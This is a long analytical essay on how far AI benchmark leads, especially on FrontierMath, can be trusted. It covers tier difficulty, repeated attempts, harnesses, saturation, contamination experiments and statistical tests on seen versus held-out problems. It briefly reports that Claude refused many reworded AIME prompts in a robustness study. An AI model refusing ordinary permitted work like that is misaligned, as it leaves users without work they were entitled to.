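This reading works only if the higher tiers are harder for models, not only for people. OpenAI's scores for o3-mini, 32% overall and 28% on Tier 3, cast doubt on that. Tier 3 made up roughly a quarter of the problems, so the model must have solved about 33% of the rest. That makes Tier 3 only a quarter of a unit harder than the other tiers on the Rasch scale. By contrast, Glazer's solve rates of roughly 40% on Tier 1 and 10% on Tier 3 put those two tiers 1.8 units apart.

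*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that if a model does about as well on research-level problems as on olympiad-level ones, it is probably because a similar share of the problems in each tier turned out to be "unexpectedly idea-less and simple for the AI". The model probably has the skills of neither a researcher nor a medallist. A mathematician rates a problem as hard if it takes years of background and several days of work. A model that has read the background and can run code all day may find such a problem easy but fail on one that needs only a single unusual idea. In a comment on the essay, one of the problem writers added that the problems differ greatly in how guessable they are and in whether they call for deep or broad skills.

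The o3-mini numbers are weak evidence for this on their own. Tier 3 has about 45 problems, so the 28% score has a standard error of nearly seven points, and the real drop from the easier tiers could be as much as 20 points. Epoch AI's own run had also shown a steep decline after Tier 1.

Later results point the same way, though. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% and 38%. Claude Fable 5 then scored 87% and 88%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the difference in difficulty between the tiers had been the same for Fable 5 as for Gemini 3 Pro, the Rasch formula would have predicted a Tier 4 score of about 72%. Repairs to the test may explain part of the discrepancy. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the update accompanying Fable 5's result corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Some of the old tier's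 apparent difficulty may have come from mistakes in the problems that no model could get past.

Epoch AI has proposed another way to divide up a gain, without human ratings. It separates problems that some model had already solved from those that none had. Progress on the first group means better reliability, while solving problems in the second means that models can do something they previously couldn't. Four of the 15 problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved had not been solved by any model before, which is stronger evidence for its record than the 12.5 points are.

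### More attempts and more effort

The gap between two companies also depends on which versions of their models are compared. GPT-5.2 Pro, which spends more computation on each problem than ordinary GPT-5.2, set a record that puts OpenAI 12 points ahead of Google. Ordinary GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" effort setting scored 17% in The Decoder's chart, two points behind Google.

The simplest way to spend more computation is to try again. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. In Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3, it rose as follows:

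| Attempts | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

If GPT-5 had had a 29% chance of solving each problem, two attempts would have solved half of them and eight would have solved 94%. Its actual score rose much more slowly with extra attempts, so GPT-5 must have solved some problems almost every time and others never or almost never. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. ChatGPT Agent, which can also search the web, gained more from repeated attempts, rising from 27% with one attempt to 49% with 16.

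Extra attempts can therefore create a large gap, up to a limit. GPT-5's score over 32 attempts is 17 points higher than its score on one. On 290 problems, that gap is far too large to be explained by chance, but it isn't evidence that one model is better than another because both scores come from the same model.

A high pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k runs, is also less useful than it looks. A user has no answer key to identify the correct answer, and taking the most common answer fails on problems that the model solves only occasionally. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 at its xhigh setting solved 38% of Tier 4 problems at least once in ten runs, and that GPT-5.4 Pro solved the same share in one run. The Pro result is stronger because a single run allowed only one answer per problem.

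Choosing the best result afterwards, as OpenAI did across effort levels for GPT-6 Astra, has a similar effect to allowing more attempts. Even if effort level made no difference, the best of several runs would usually score higher than their average.

### The software around the model

A scaffold can matter more than a change of model. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a system for assisting research mathematicians that divides a problem among several agents. Some search the literature, write and test code, and attempt proofs, while others review the results and send faulty work back. Most of the agents run on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the paper, that model scored 19% on Tier 4 by itself, while the full system solved 23 of the 48 problems, or 48%. Epoch AI staff entered the problems, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

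The gap is 29 points, which is more than three standard errors and over twice GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Pro. The same model did most of the work on both sides. The paper attributes the gap to the parallel lines of work, the reviews and the tools. That is plausible, but the system also had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, whereas models in Epoch AI's scaffold have a fixed token limit. Some of its agents could also use Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system. To isolate the design's contribution, someone would have to give the plain model the same amount of computation, for instance through many separate attempts and a vote.

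Earlier AI systems had already solved all but three of the 23 problems, so most of what the scaffold added was the ability to solve problems that some other model could already solve.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the test built around unfamiliar games, show a scaffold at work without any extra computation. The two scores that Buntz reported, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the full set:

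| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The two well-known scores come from different effort levels, so they are not quite comparable. The choice of harness changes the score by 45 points at high effort and by 80 points at low effort.

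Reasoning effort greatly affects GPT-6 Astra's performance with the standard harness but hardly affects it with the adapter, where the model plays almost perfectly even with no reasoning effort. A researcher who had only the standard harness would conclude that the model needs long reasoning to play these games. The adapter also cost less at every effort level. On the games the model solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it did not have to work out the same things repeatedly.

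ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models from different companies under identical, minimal conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it, which is closer to what a paying customer gets. ARC Prize now publishes both results, but OpenAI's launch table may have mixed them. The table listed 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI stated in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness. If the Claude score came from the standard harness, Astra's lead on that harness was 32.5 points, less than half the lead in the table.

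Giving every model the same allowance would help, but the testers have to decide what to equalise. An equal token limit favours a model that reasons concisely, and an equal budget favours one that its maker sells cheaply. Adamczewski and Bloom equalised the budget in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a newer benchmark made of open problems. They gave each of five models $300 per problem and ran all of them in one published harness.

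### When the test runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported on 12 September, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem still unsolved by any model. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The Rasch formula explains why little can be learned from scores near the top of the scale. On the clustered test, a gain of three units of ability raised the score from 1.8% to 26.9%. The same gain would raise the score of a model that started at an ability of 8 from 98.2% to 99.9%. On a test of 41 problems, that difference is less than one problem, so a single wrong answer in the key would hide it.

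GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is not statistically significant. Astra missed one of the 41 problems and Fable missed five. In the best case for Astra, Fable also missed the problem that Astra missed, which leaves four disagreements, all in Astra's favour. Two equally good models would split four disagreements this unevenly one time in eight. Because Fable solved 36 problems, even a perfect score on a single run would not have given Astra a statistically significant lead, since equally good models would split five disagreements five to none one time in 16. Repeated runs would show more precisely how the two models compare on these 41 problems, but they would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few problems.

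Harder tests have the same weakness when scores are close to zero. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Solving even one is remarkable, since mathematicians had not managed it. But GPT-6 Astra's lead over each of the other models rests on only two problems. If two equally capable models differed on two problems, the same model would solve both half the time by chance.

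## Experiments with altered problems and deliberate test preparation

A lead far too large to be due to chance can still come from preparation. Researchers have looked for this by altering a test's problems to see whether the score holds, and by deliberately training a model on the test, or on something close to it, to measure how much its score rises. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, so the evidence comes mainly from school, competition and university mathematics, and partly from logic and programming tests.

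### Degrees of novelty

Researchers use "unseen" for problems that differ a great deal in how new they are. It helps to separate five degrees.

| Degree | What is new to the model | What could still help it |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The phrasing, or the names of the variables | A memorised answer |
| New numbers | The constants, and usually the answer | A memorised solution |
| New statement | The problem itself | A published solution to a problem that works the same way |
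| Unpublished solution | Any written solution, even in other terms | Similar arguments in print |
| No close analogue | Any published argument of the same kind | General mathematical knowledge |

One 2011 problem from the Putnam, a yearly contest for North American undergraduates, is to count the points of a grid, with coordinates from 0 to 2011, that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) renamed the variables and extended the grid to 4680, which changes the answer to 23,398. A model that repeated a memorised 10,053 would fail this version. But both answers equal 5N − 2, where N is the largest coordinate, so a model that remembered the published solution would only need to substitute the new N.

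An altered version of a published problem can reach the third degree at most. To reach the fourth, a problem must have a solution nobody has published, like those in FrontierMath's held-out set. Only someone who knows the literature can say whether a problem reaches the fifth.

### Altered school problems

The best-known test with newly written problems was based on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write a matching set of 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, enough to erase an 8-point lead over a model whose score did not drop. Scores fell for Phi and Mistral models of almost every size, but fell little or not at all for the leading models of the time,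 including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Even the models whose scores dropped could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and its maker is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

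In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new wording and numbers, and tested 25 models. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original questions than their average on the new versions. Changing the names made little difference, but changing the numbers made more, which is what we would expect if the models had memorised answers. Scores for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B hardly dropped.

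The paper also treats the spread in scores between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning, since Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 100-question versions were more than 12 points apart. That inference is weak because a model that scores around 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so chance alone could produce such a range over 50 versions.

In a further experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to problems that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. One model lost more than 65 points on questions like this, and even the score of o1-preview, then among the strongest models, fell considerably. This is a real weakness, but a different one from memorisation.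 A model that had never seen this question could still have learned from thousands of textbook problems that every number in a question matters.

### Altered competition and university problems

Changes in wording now seem to affect the leading models much less. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 mechanical text changes to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Of the eight models tested, the frontier ones mostly handled the changes well, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts, which lowered its score but isn't evidence about its reasoning. Models with downloadable weights did worse, with their average scores falling by up to 54%.

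Expert editing can lower a model's success rate more than mechanical changes do. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) used specialists' knowledge of a problem's conventions and unstated assumptions to reword the problem without changing its answer. On one olympiad-style problem, the rewording cut the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 70% to 20%. A result from a single problem is little evidence of how common such failures are.

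In Putnam-AXIOM, Gulati and colleagues wrote variants of 100 Putnam problems. They changed only the names and wording in 63 of them, and also changed the numbers in the other 37. All the models scored lower on the variants. The size of the drop is unclear for o1-preview, the strongest model. The abstract gives it as 19.6 points, while the results section gives it as 17%, and the figures in that section appear to be shares of the original score.

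The largest study of this kind, *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025), covers 18 models and all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Software made four versions of each problem with new variable names, which ranged from helpful to misleading to garbled. It also rewrote each problem once with a new setting and a new answer, such that the original solution plan still works. For example, a 1938 problem about a buoy made of two cones became a problem about a single cone. The solution follows the same five steps but ends with a cubic equation instead of a simple formula.

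New names lowered the models' scores by between one and three points on average, depending on the kind of name, and rewrites lowered them by about ten. Every model scored lower on the rewrites.

| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 63.5% | 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 45.5% | 14.6 |
| o3 | 51.5% | 38.6% | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.8% | 6.6% | 13.2 |
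| DeepSeek-Prover | 15.5% | 9.2% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 3.0% | 3.4 |

Large leads changed little on the rewritten problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 27 points ahead of o3 on the originals and 25 points ahead on the rewrites, and its 18-point lead over Grok 4 did not change. Smaller leads were less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was four points ahead of DeepSeek-Prover on the originals but nearly three behind on the rewrites. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, scores fell, but the original scores were still a fair guide to which models were much better.

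Hao and colleagues also report that, once the names changed, models missed about a third of the problems they had solved before. But the models also solved renamed problems they had missed before, so the total score fell by only a few points. Each model had only one attempt per version, so much of the third must be luck.

New competitions provide unseen problems without anyone having to alter old ones. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five models on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which appeared after all five had finished training. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem both in its maker's coding agent and in AutoFyn, the scaffold that the report introduces. The other models' results depended more on the software, and GLM 5.2's score rose from 20.7 to 32.0 out of 42 when it was run in AutoFyn. Six problems are too few to rank models,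 but memorised answers cannot explain a full score on new problems, so a frontier model can do more than repeat contest problems it has seen.

### Whether altered problems are simply harder

A drop in score on altered problems is weak evidence of memorization if the new problems are harder, as some clearly are. For example, one of the longer questions in GSM-Symbolic adds a third price band and a discount to a telephone bill. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple changes, which leave the method of solution intact, from hard changes, which make that method fail and require more advanced skills. A drop on the hard changes could therefore come from novelty, difficulty or both.

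GSM1k has the best controls for differences between the old and new problems. Zhang and colleagues showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one new, and paid them to find the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen other people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.1 of the old ones and 4.4 of the new. Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, though models of that age solve few such problems. The uneven drops in score are further evidence that the new problems aren't harder, because harder problems would have lowered the scores of GPT and Claude models too.

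Hao and colleagues gave a language model each Putnam problem and its rewrite, with solutions, without telling it which was the original or showing it any scores. The model rated the two versions equally hard in 537 pairs, the rewrite harder in 487 and the rewrite easier in 27. Scores dropped by an average of 3.4 points on the equally hard pairs and about ten points on the full set, so the average drop on the other pairs must have been about 17 points. On the 537 equally hard problems, the kind of renaming that hurt scores most lowered them by 2.0 points.

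Under the Rasch formula, if the rewrites were uniformly harder, every model should fall by about the same distance on the ability scale. Of the 18 models, 15 fell by between half a unit and one unit, so added difficulty explains most of the ten points. The remaining drop is probably real, since 17 of the models show it, but it is too small to support the paper's conclusion that carrying a plan into a new setting is the models' main weakness. However, the judge was a language model, and its difficulty ratings may differ from those of other judges.

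The score of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, dropped by 24 points on a sample of these problems, so the effect hasn't disappeared. But this check included the harder rewrites, and the model produced no usable solution in about a fifth of its attempts at them.

When a model leaves more of the new problems unfinished, its lower score on them can also be mistaken for evidence that it memorised the old ones. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model on AIME problems from before and after its training ended. The model scored 58.5% on the old problems and 36.7% on the new ones. It finished its reasoning on 62% of the old problems but only 37% of the new, and it correctly answered every new problem it finished. The paper suggests that the new problems were harder or less familiar. Memorisation may still have contributed, since a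 model will probably finish sooner on a problem it has partly memorised.

### Training on the test

The other approach is to contaminate a model on purpose. Gulati and colleagues trained a model on Putnam problems, and its score rose from 23% to 80% on the 100 originals and from 12% to 33% on the variants. They concluded that it had memorised the originals. Better mathematics may explain little of even the 21-point gain on the variants, because 63 of them changed only names and wording and kept their original answers.

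Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran a more careful version with Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They trained it on half of a test, either as exact copies or as rewritten problems with the same underlying logic, and then tested it on both halves. The tests were MuSR (mystery-style puzzles), ZebraLogic (logic grids) and MBPP (short programming tasks), none of which is mathematical.

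| Test | Training material | Gain on the half it saw | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 22 points | 21 points |
| MuSR | Rewritten | 20–22 points | 20–22 points |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 12 points | 7 points |
| ZebraLogic | Rewritten | 2 points at best | none |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 17 points | 2 points |
| MBPP | Rewritten | 9 points | 7 points |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 gained as much on problems it had never seen as on those it had trained on. Holding back half of the test would not have exposed this preparation, because the training improved the model at that type of problem in general. The gain did not carry over to a related set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing there both before and after training, so a modest improvement might not have shown. Training on rewritten MBPP tasks, however, raised the score on a second programming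 test from 55% to 67%. How far preparation carries over evidently depends on the test. The ZebraLogic result is the least reliable, since Olmo 3's original training data already contained about half of that test.

In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed rewritten MuSR puzzles into ordinary training data at a lower rate that they considered realistic, four versions of each puzzle per 10,000 examples. Three models still gained 10 to 11 points on the unseen half of the puzzles. The usual filters would not have prevented these gains. The researchers also tested developers' published methods for removing test problems on rewritten programming tasks they had found in real training data, and no single method caught more than 6.5% of the tasks.

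### Contamination and reinforcement learning

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared leaks of benchmark problems at this stage with leaks during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They used six benchmarks, most of them mathematical.

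Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on test questions and worked solutions raised its score about 9 points more than the same training on other problems. Including the test questions in a short reinforcement-learning run made no significant difference. For four models that already reasoned well, fine-tuning on the test added between 3 and 12 points. Most of the gain seems to have come from the worked solutions, since a model that gets only a reward has to find a solution by itself. But commercial training runs are far longer, so the reinforcement-learning result may not apply to them.

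Reinforcement learning can also revive the effect of test problems a model saw earlier in training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) tested this by adding GSM8K problems to a model's early training. The benefit faded as training continued, then returned after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, the contaminated model also scored higher than the uncontaminated one on clean tests of the same ability, so it may have learned some mathematics from the leaked problems, not just their answers.

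Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, investigated why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, a widely used sample from the MATH benchmark, even when its training rewards were random. They showed the model the first 60% of each problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 55% of cases and answered 54% of these incomplete problems correctly. On a newer test it completed none, and a Llama model of similar size completed only 4% of the MATH-500 problems.

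Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards reliably improved its performance, but random rewards did not. They conclude that training with random rewards had helped the model retrieve what it had memorized. Some of the MATH-500 gain also came from the model adapting to the format of the questions, and long arithmetic is a much narrower task than MATH-500. But the problems the model completed are strong evidence on their own that it had been trained on the test problems.

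Outsiders usually cannot run experiments like these on a commercial model, and looking for traces of contamination in its outputs is unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that a little reinforcement learning hid most of the traces. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that older detection methods do little better than guessing when contamination happens during reinforcement learning. That paper's own method does better, and *LaRA* (2026) examines the model's internals instead. However, methods that need a model's internal data are of little use to outsiders.

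### Preparation without leaked problems

A company can prepare for a test without seeing its problems, for instance by buying similar ones. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, had annotators write 2,108 problems to imitate GSM8K. Of these, 1,375 passed every check, and people could barely tell the final set from GSM8K. Scale AI used the set as a test, but a developer could have trained on it. Research-level problems cost far more to write, though software can produce variations of them. Hao and colleagues' program rewrote the whole Putnam archive in under three hours, and the same method could also produce training material for altered tests.

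It is uncertain how much such material would add to a score. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on problems that resembled the test only in topic did not really help, and it hurt performance on ZebraLogic. The problems that helped shared their logic with actual test items. None of these experiments measured how imitation problems affect performance on research-level mathematics, which a reader would need to know to judge a lead on FrontierMath.

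The choice of reward is another form of preparation. Wu and colleagues describe the usual reward in mathematics, which is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. FrontierMath awards points in the same way. A model trained with this reward learns to reach correct short answers by any route that works, including a good guess or an unproved assumption. Gulati and colleagues found that o1-preview's Putnam solutions often reached the right answer through claims the model never justified, and a human marker would have given such solutions little credit. The training is legitimate and the skill is useful, but the training will raise scores on answer-only tests more than it improves the ability to write proofs.

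A developer can also build many versions of a model and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The site let companies test several variants privately before choosing one to publish. In a simulation, a weaker family of models that entered several variants overtook a stronger family that entered only one.

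GPT-5 Pro's two runs on FrontierMath Tier 4 give a rough idea of how much choosing the best of several variants could raise a mathematics score. The runs disagreed on four problems, which implies that luck typically moves a single score by about 1.4 problems. The best of ten equally good variants would then score about two problems out of 48, or four percentage points, above their average. That would have been enough to overturn GPT-5 Pro's one-problem lead over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

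A developer can select this way only if it can run the test privately, as OpenAI could with most of FrontierMath. Running the winning variant again would remove the part of its advantage that came from luck. Any part that came from the variant being better suited to those particular problems would remain in a rerun and shrink only on new problems.

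## Comparing scores on seen and held-out problems

Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data, but they can check indirectly whether a model learned from FrontierMath's solutions. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has the solutions to most of the problems, and Epoch AI has withheld the rest. A model trained on the solutions OpenAI has should do better on those problems than on equally hard ones whose solutions were withheld, while a model that learned nothing from the solutions should do about equally well on both.

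For this comparison, a problem should count as held out only if Epoch AI withheld at least its solution from OpenAI. All other problems count as seen, whether or not anyone trained on them. Some people use "held out" more loosely. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI mentioned in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI employees had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out", although the company could read most of it. They presumably meant that OpenAI kept the problems out of training, which outsiders have to take on trust.

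Epoch AI described OpenAI's access to the private problems of the original version as follows.

| Part of the benchmark | Seen | Held out, but OpenAI had the statement | Held out, statement included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 28 | 0 | 20 |

### The published results

Epoch AI has published separate scores on the two sets for three models, all of them from OpenAI.

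| Model | Part | Seen | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs together | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Training on the solutions should have the opposite effect, and Epoch AI summed up GPT-5.2 Pro's result as "no evidence of over-fitting". A model did better on the seen problems only on Tiers 1–3.

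Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables of counts, gives the probability of so uneven a split if access made no difference and the two sets were equally hard. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems. If a lottery had picked the 20 held-out problems, the chance that exactly k of those 15 were among them would be

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(28, 15 − k) / C(48, 15),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. On average, about six of the 15 would be held out. The chance of exactly ten is 1.7%, and adding every other outcome at least as improbable, in either direction, brings the total to 2.7%. The same calculation gives 7% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 25% for GPT-5 Pro.

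Only GPT-5.2 Pro shows a difference between seen and held-out problems that is significant at the usual 5% level, and it did worse on the seen ones. Training on solutions should not make a model worse at the same problems, so contamination is unlikely to explain the gap. The most likely explanations are chance and the seen problems being harder.

Luck is hard to rule out because there are several results to choose from. *MathConstruct* (2025), which introduces a benchmark based on competition problems, checked for contamination by comparing 12 models' scores on the original problems and on reworded versions. One model, o1-mini, did better on the originals by 4.0 points, with a margin of error of 3.6. That is significant for a single model, but with 12 models there is nearly an even chance that at least one will pass the 5% threshold by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold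 by the number of tests, and o1-mini's result was not significant after this correction. OpenAI's models have four published splits, so the corrected threshold is 1.25%, and GPT-5.2 Pro's p-value of 2.7% is too high to meet it.

The three Tier 4 results are also not independent confirmations, because all three models attempted the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved. If those problems happened to be mostly in the held-out set, each new model would show much the same pattern.

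A subtler explanation is that OpenAI could remove training text that overlaps with the seen problems but not with the 20 it lacked, which might slightly favour the held-out set. The effect is probably small on Tier 4, because the research papers that would help with a problem seldom share its wording.

If the seen problems are harder, the Tier 4 results are less reassuring than they look. Training on the solutions to the seen problems might have raised a model's score on them from 10% to 25%, which would still be below its 55% on an easier held-out set. The results show no sign of contamination, but they don't rule it out.

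The held-out problems are better evidence about the scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 problems whose statements and solutions Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI, so memorised solutions can't explain those results. Those 11 problems alone make up 23% of the tier, more than the 19% Gemini 3 Pro had scored on the whole tier.

### How large an advantage could go unnoticed

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10.4 points higher on the seen problems. The standard error of the difference is

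√(0.519 × 0.481 / 237 + 0.415 × 0.585 / 53) = 7.5 points.

The gap is 1.4 standard errors, so Epoch AI is right that it is not statistically significant. But the 95% range runs from 4 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the seen ones, so the data do not rule out a large advantage on the seen problems.

If the two sets are equally hard, the held-out score of 42% is the best estimate of how GPT-5.4 Pro would have done on all 290 problems without the solutions. Epoch AI reported 50% for the whole set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%, so a 12-point lead would shrink to four points. But the held-out problems might be harder for every model, in which case Gemini's score on them would be below 38% and the lead might not shrink at all.

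The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect. If training on the solutions had given GPT-5.4 Pro a ten-point advantage, a comparison of 237 seen problems with 53 held-out ones would have reached statistical significance only about one time in four. For 80% power, the advantage would have to be about 21 points, or about 40 points on Tier 4.

Small held-out sets cause most of this weakness. The 53 held-out problems contribute about four fifths of the variance in the Tiers 1–3 comparison. Detecting a ten-point advantage 80% of the time would take about 390 seen and 390 held-out problems, together more than twice as many as FrontierMath contains. A held-out set of 20 or 50 problems can expose wholesale memorisation, but it cannot rule out a modest advantage from seen problems, which might change the ranking of two models with close scores.

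### Using rivals to measure difficulty

The difference in difficulty is easier to deal with than the shortage of problems. Google, Anthropic and xAI do not have the solutions to either set. If the seen problems are harder, their models should do worse on them too, by a similar amount. The advantage to look for is therefore

(A seen − A held out) − (B seen − B held out),

where A is the model whose developer had the solutions and B is a rival whose developer did not. Economists call this a difference in differences.

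An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a benchmark has 100 seen and 100 held-out problems.

| Invented scores | Seen | Held out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, whose developer had the solutions | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Model B, whose developer did not | 30% | 50% | −20 points |

Model A scores 50% on both the seen and the held-out problems, so its scores alone give no sign that it trained on the solutions. Model B also scores 50% on the held-out problems but only 30% on the seen ones, which shows that the seen problems are much harder. Since the models tie on the held-out problems, A should also have scored about 30% on the seen ones without help. Training on the solutions would explain its 20 extra points, which account for its entire lead in the overall score, 50% to 40%.

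Whether a 20-point advantage could be luck depends on how often only one of the two models solves a problem. Suppose A alone solved 25 of the seen problems and B alone solved five, and each alone solved ten of the held-out ones. The standard error of the advantage would be 6.8 points, so 20 points is almost three standard errors. With only 28 seen and 20 held-out problems, as on Tier 4, the same percentages would give a standard error of 14 points, which is too large to rule out luck. Comparing with a rival model removes the bias from unequal difficulty, but it does not make up for having few problems.

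The two models should also have similar overall scores. Under the Rasch formula, a set that is one unit harder lowers a 50% score to 27% but an 88% score only to 73%. The stronger model loses eight points less, so it would appear to have an advantage even though neither model had any help. Comparing odds instead of percentages avoids this problem. A rival may also be weak in a subject that is common in the seen set, which is a reason to use several rivals.

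Epoch AI has not published such a comparison, and the counts it has published are not enough to make one. Gemini 3 Pro solved nine Tier 4 problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro also solved at least seven of them. Only five of the 15 problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved were seen problems, so at least two of Gemini's nine, and possibly all of them, were held out.

If Gemini solved two of the held-out problems, it solved 10% of them and 25% of the seen ones. The seen problems would then not look harder, and there would be no reason to suspect that GPT-5.2 Pro had benefited from the solutions. If Gemini solved nine, GPT-5.2 Pro would lead by only ten to nine on the held-out problems but by five to none on the seen ones, much like the invented example. Epoch AI already has the problem-by-problem results and, as its 2025 statement confirms, is allowed to publish at least those for the core set, so it could answer part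 of the question without running new tests.

### The corrected benchmark

Neither Epoch AI's page on the corrected Tier 4 nor OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra separates seen from held-out problems.

The overall scores still show that a developer can do very well without FrontierMath's solutions. Anthropic does not have them. Its Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 early in 2026, according to The Decoder. In June, its Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected tier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. The solutions may have helped GPT-5.5 even so, since it might have scored lower without them.

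Epoch AI removed seven problems from Tier 4 in June. Even if all seven came from the 20 held-out problems, 13 of those remain, provided that Epoch AI has not since given any of them to OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the tier's 41 problems, so it must have solved at least 12 of the 13, and its high score cannot depend on the solutions OpenAI had.

Its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is only four problems, and all four could be among the seen problems. A fresh split could not show whether they are, because a model that misses only one problem scores nearly the same on both sets wherever the miss falls.

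### Preparation that raises both scores

Comparing scores on seen and held-out problems reveals only gains that are limited to the seen ones. Training that makes a model better at that whole type of problem raises both scores and leaves almost no gap, as it did for the mystery puzzles in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment.

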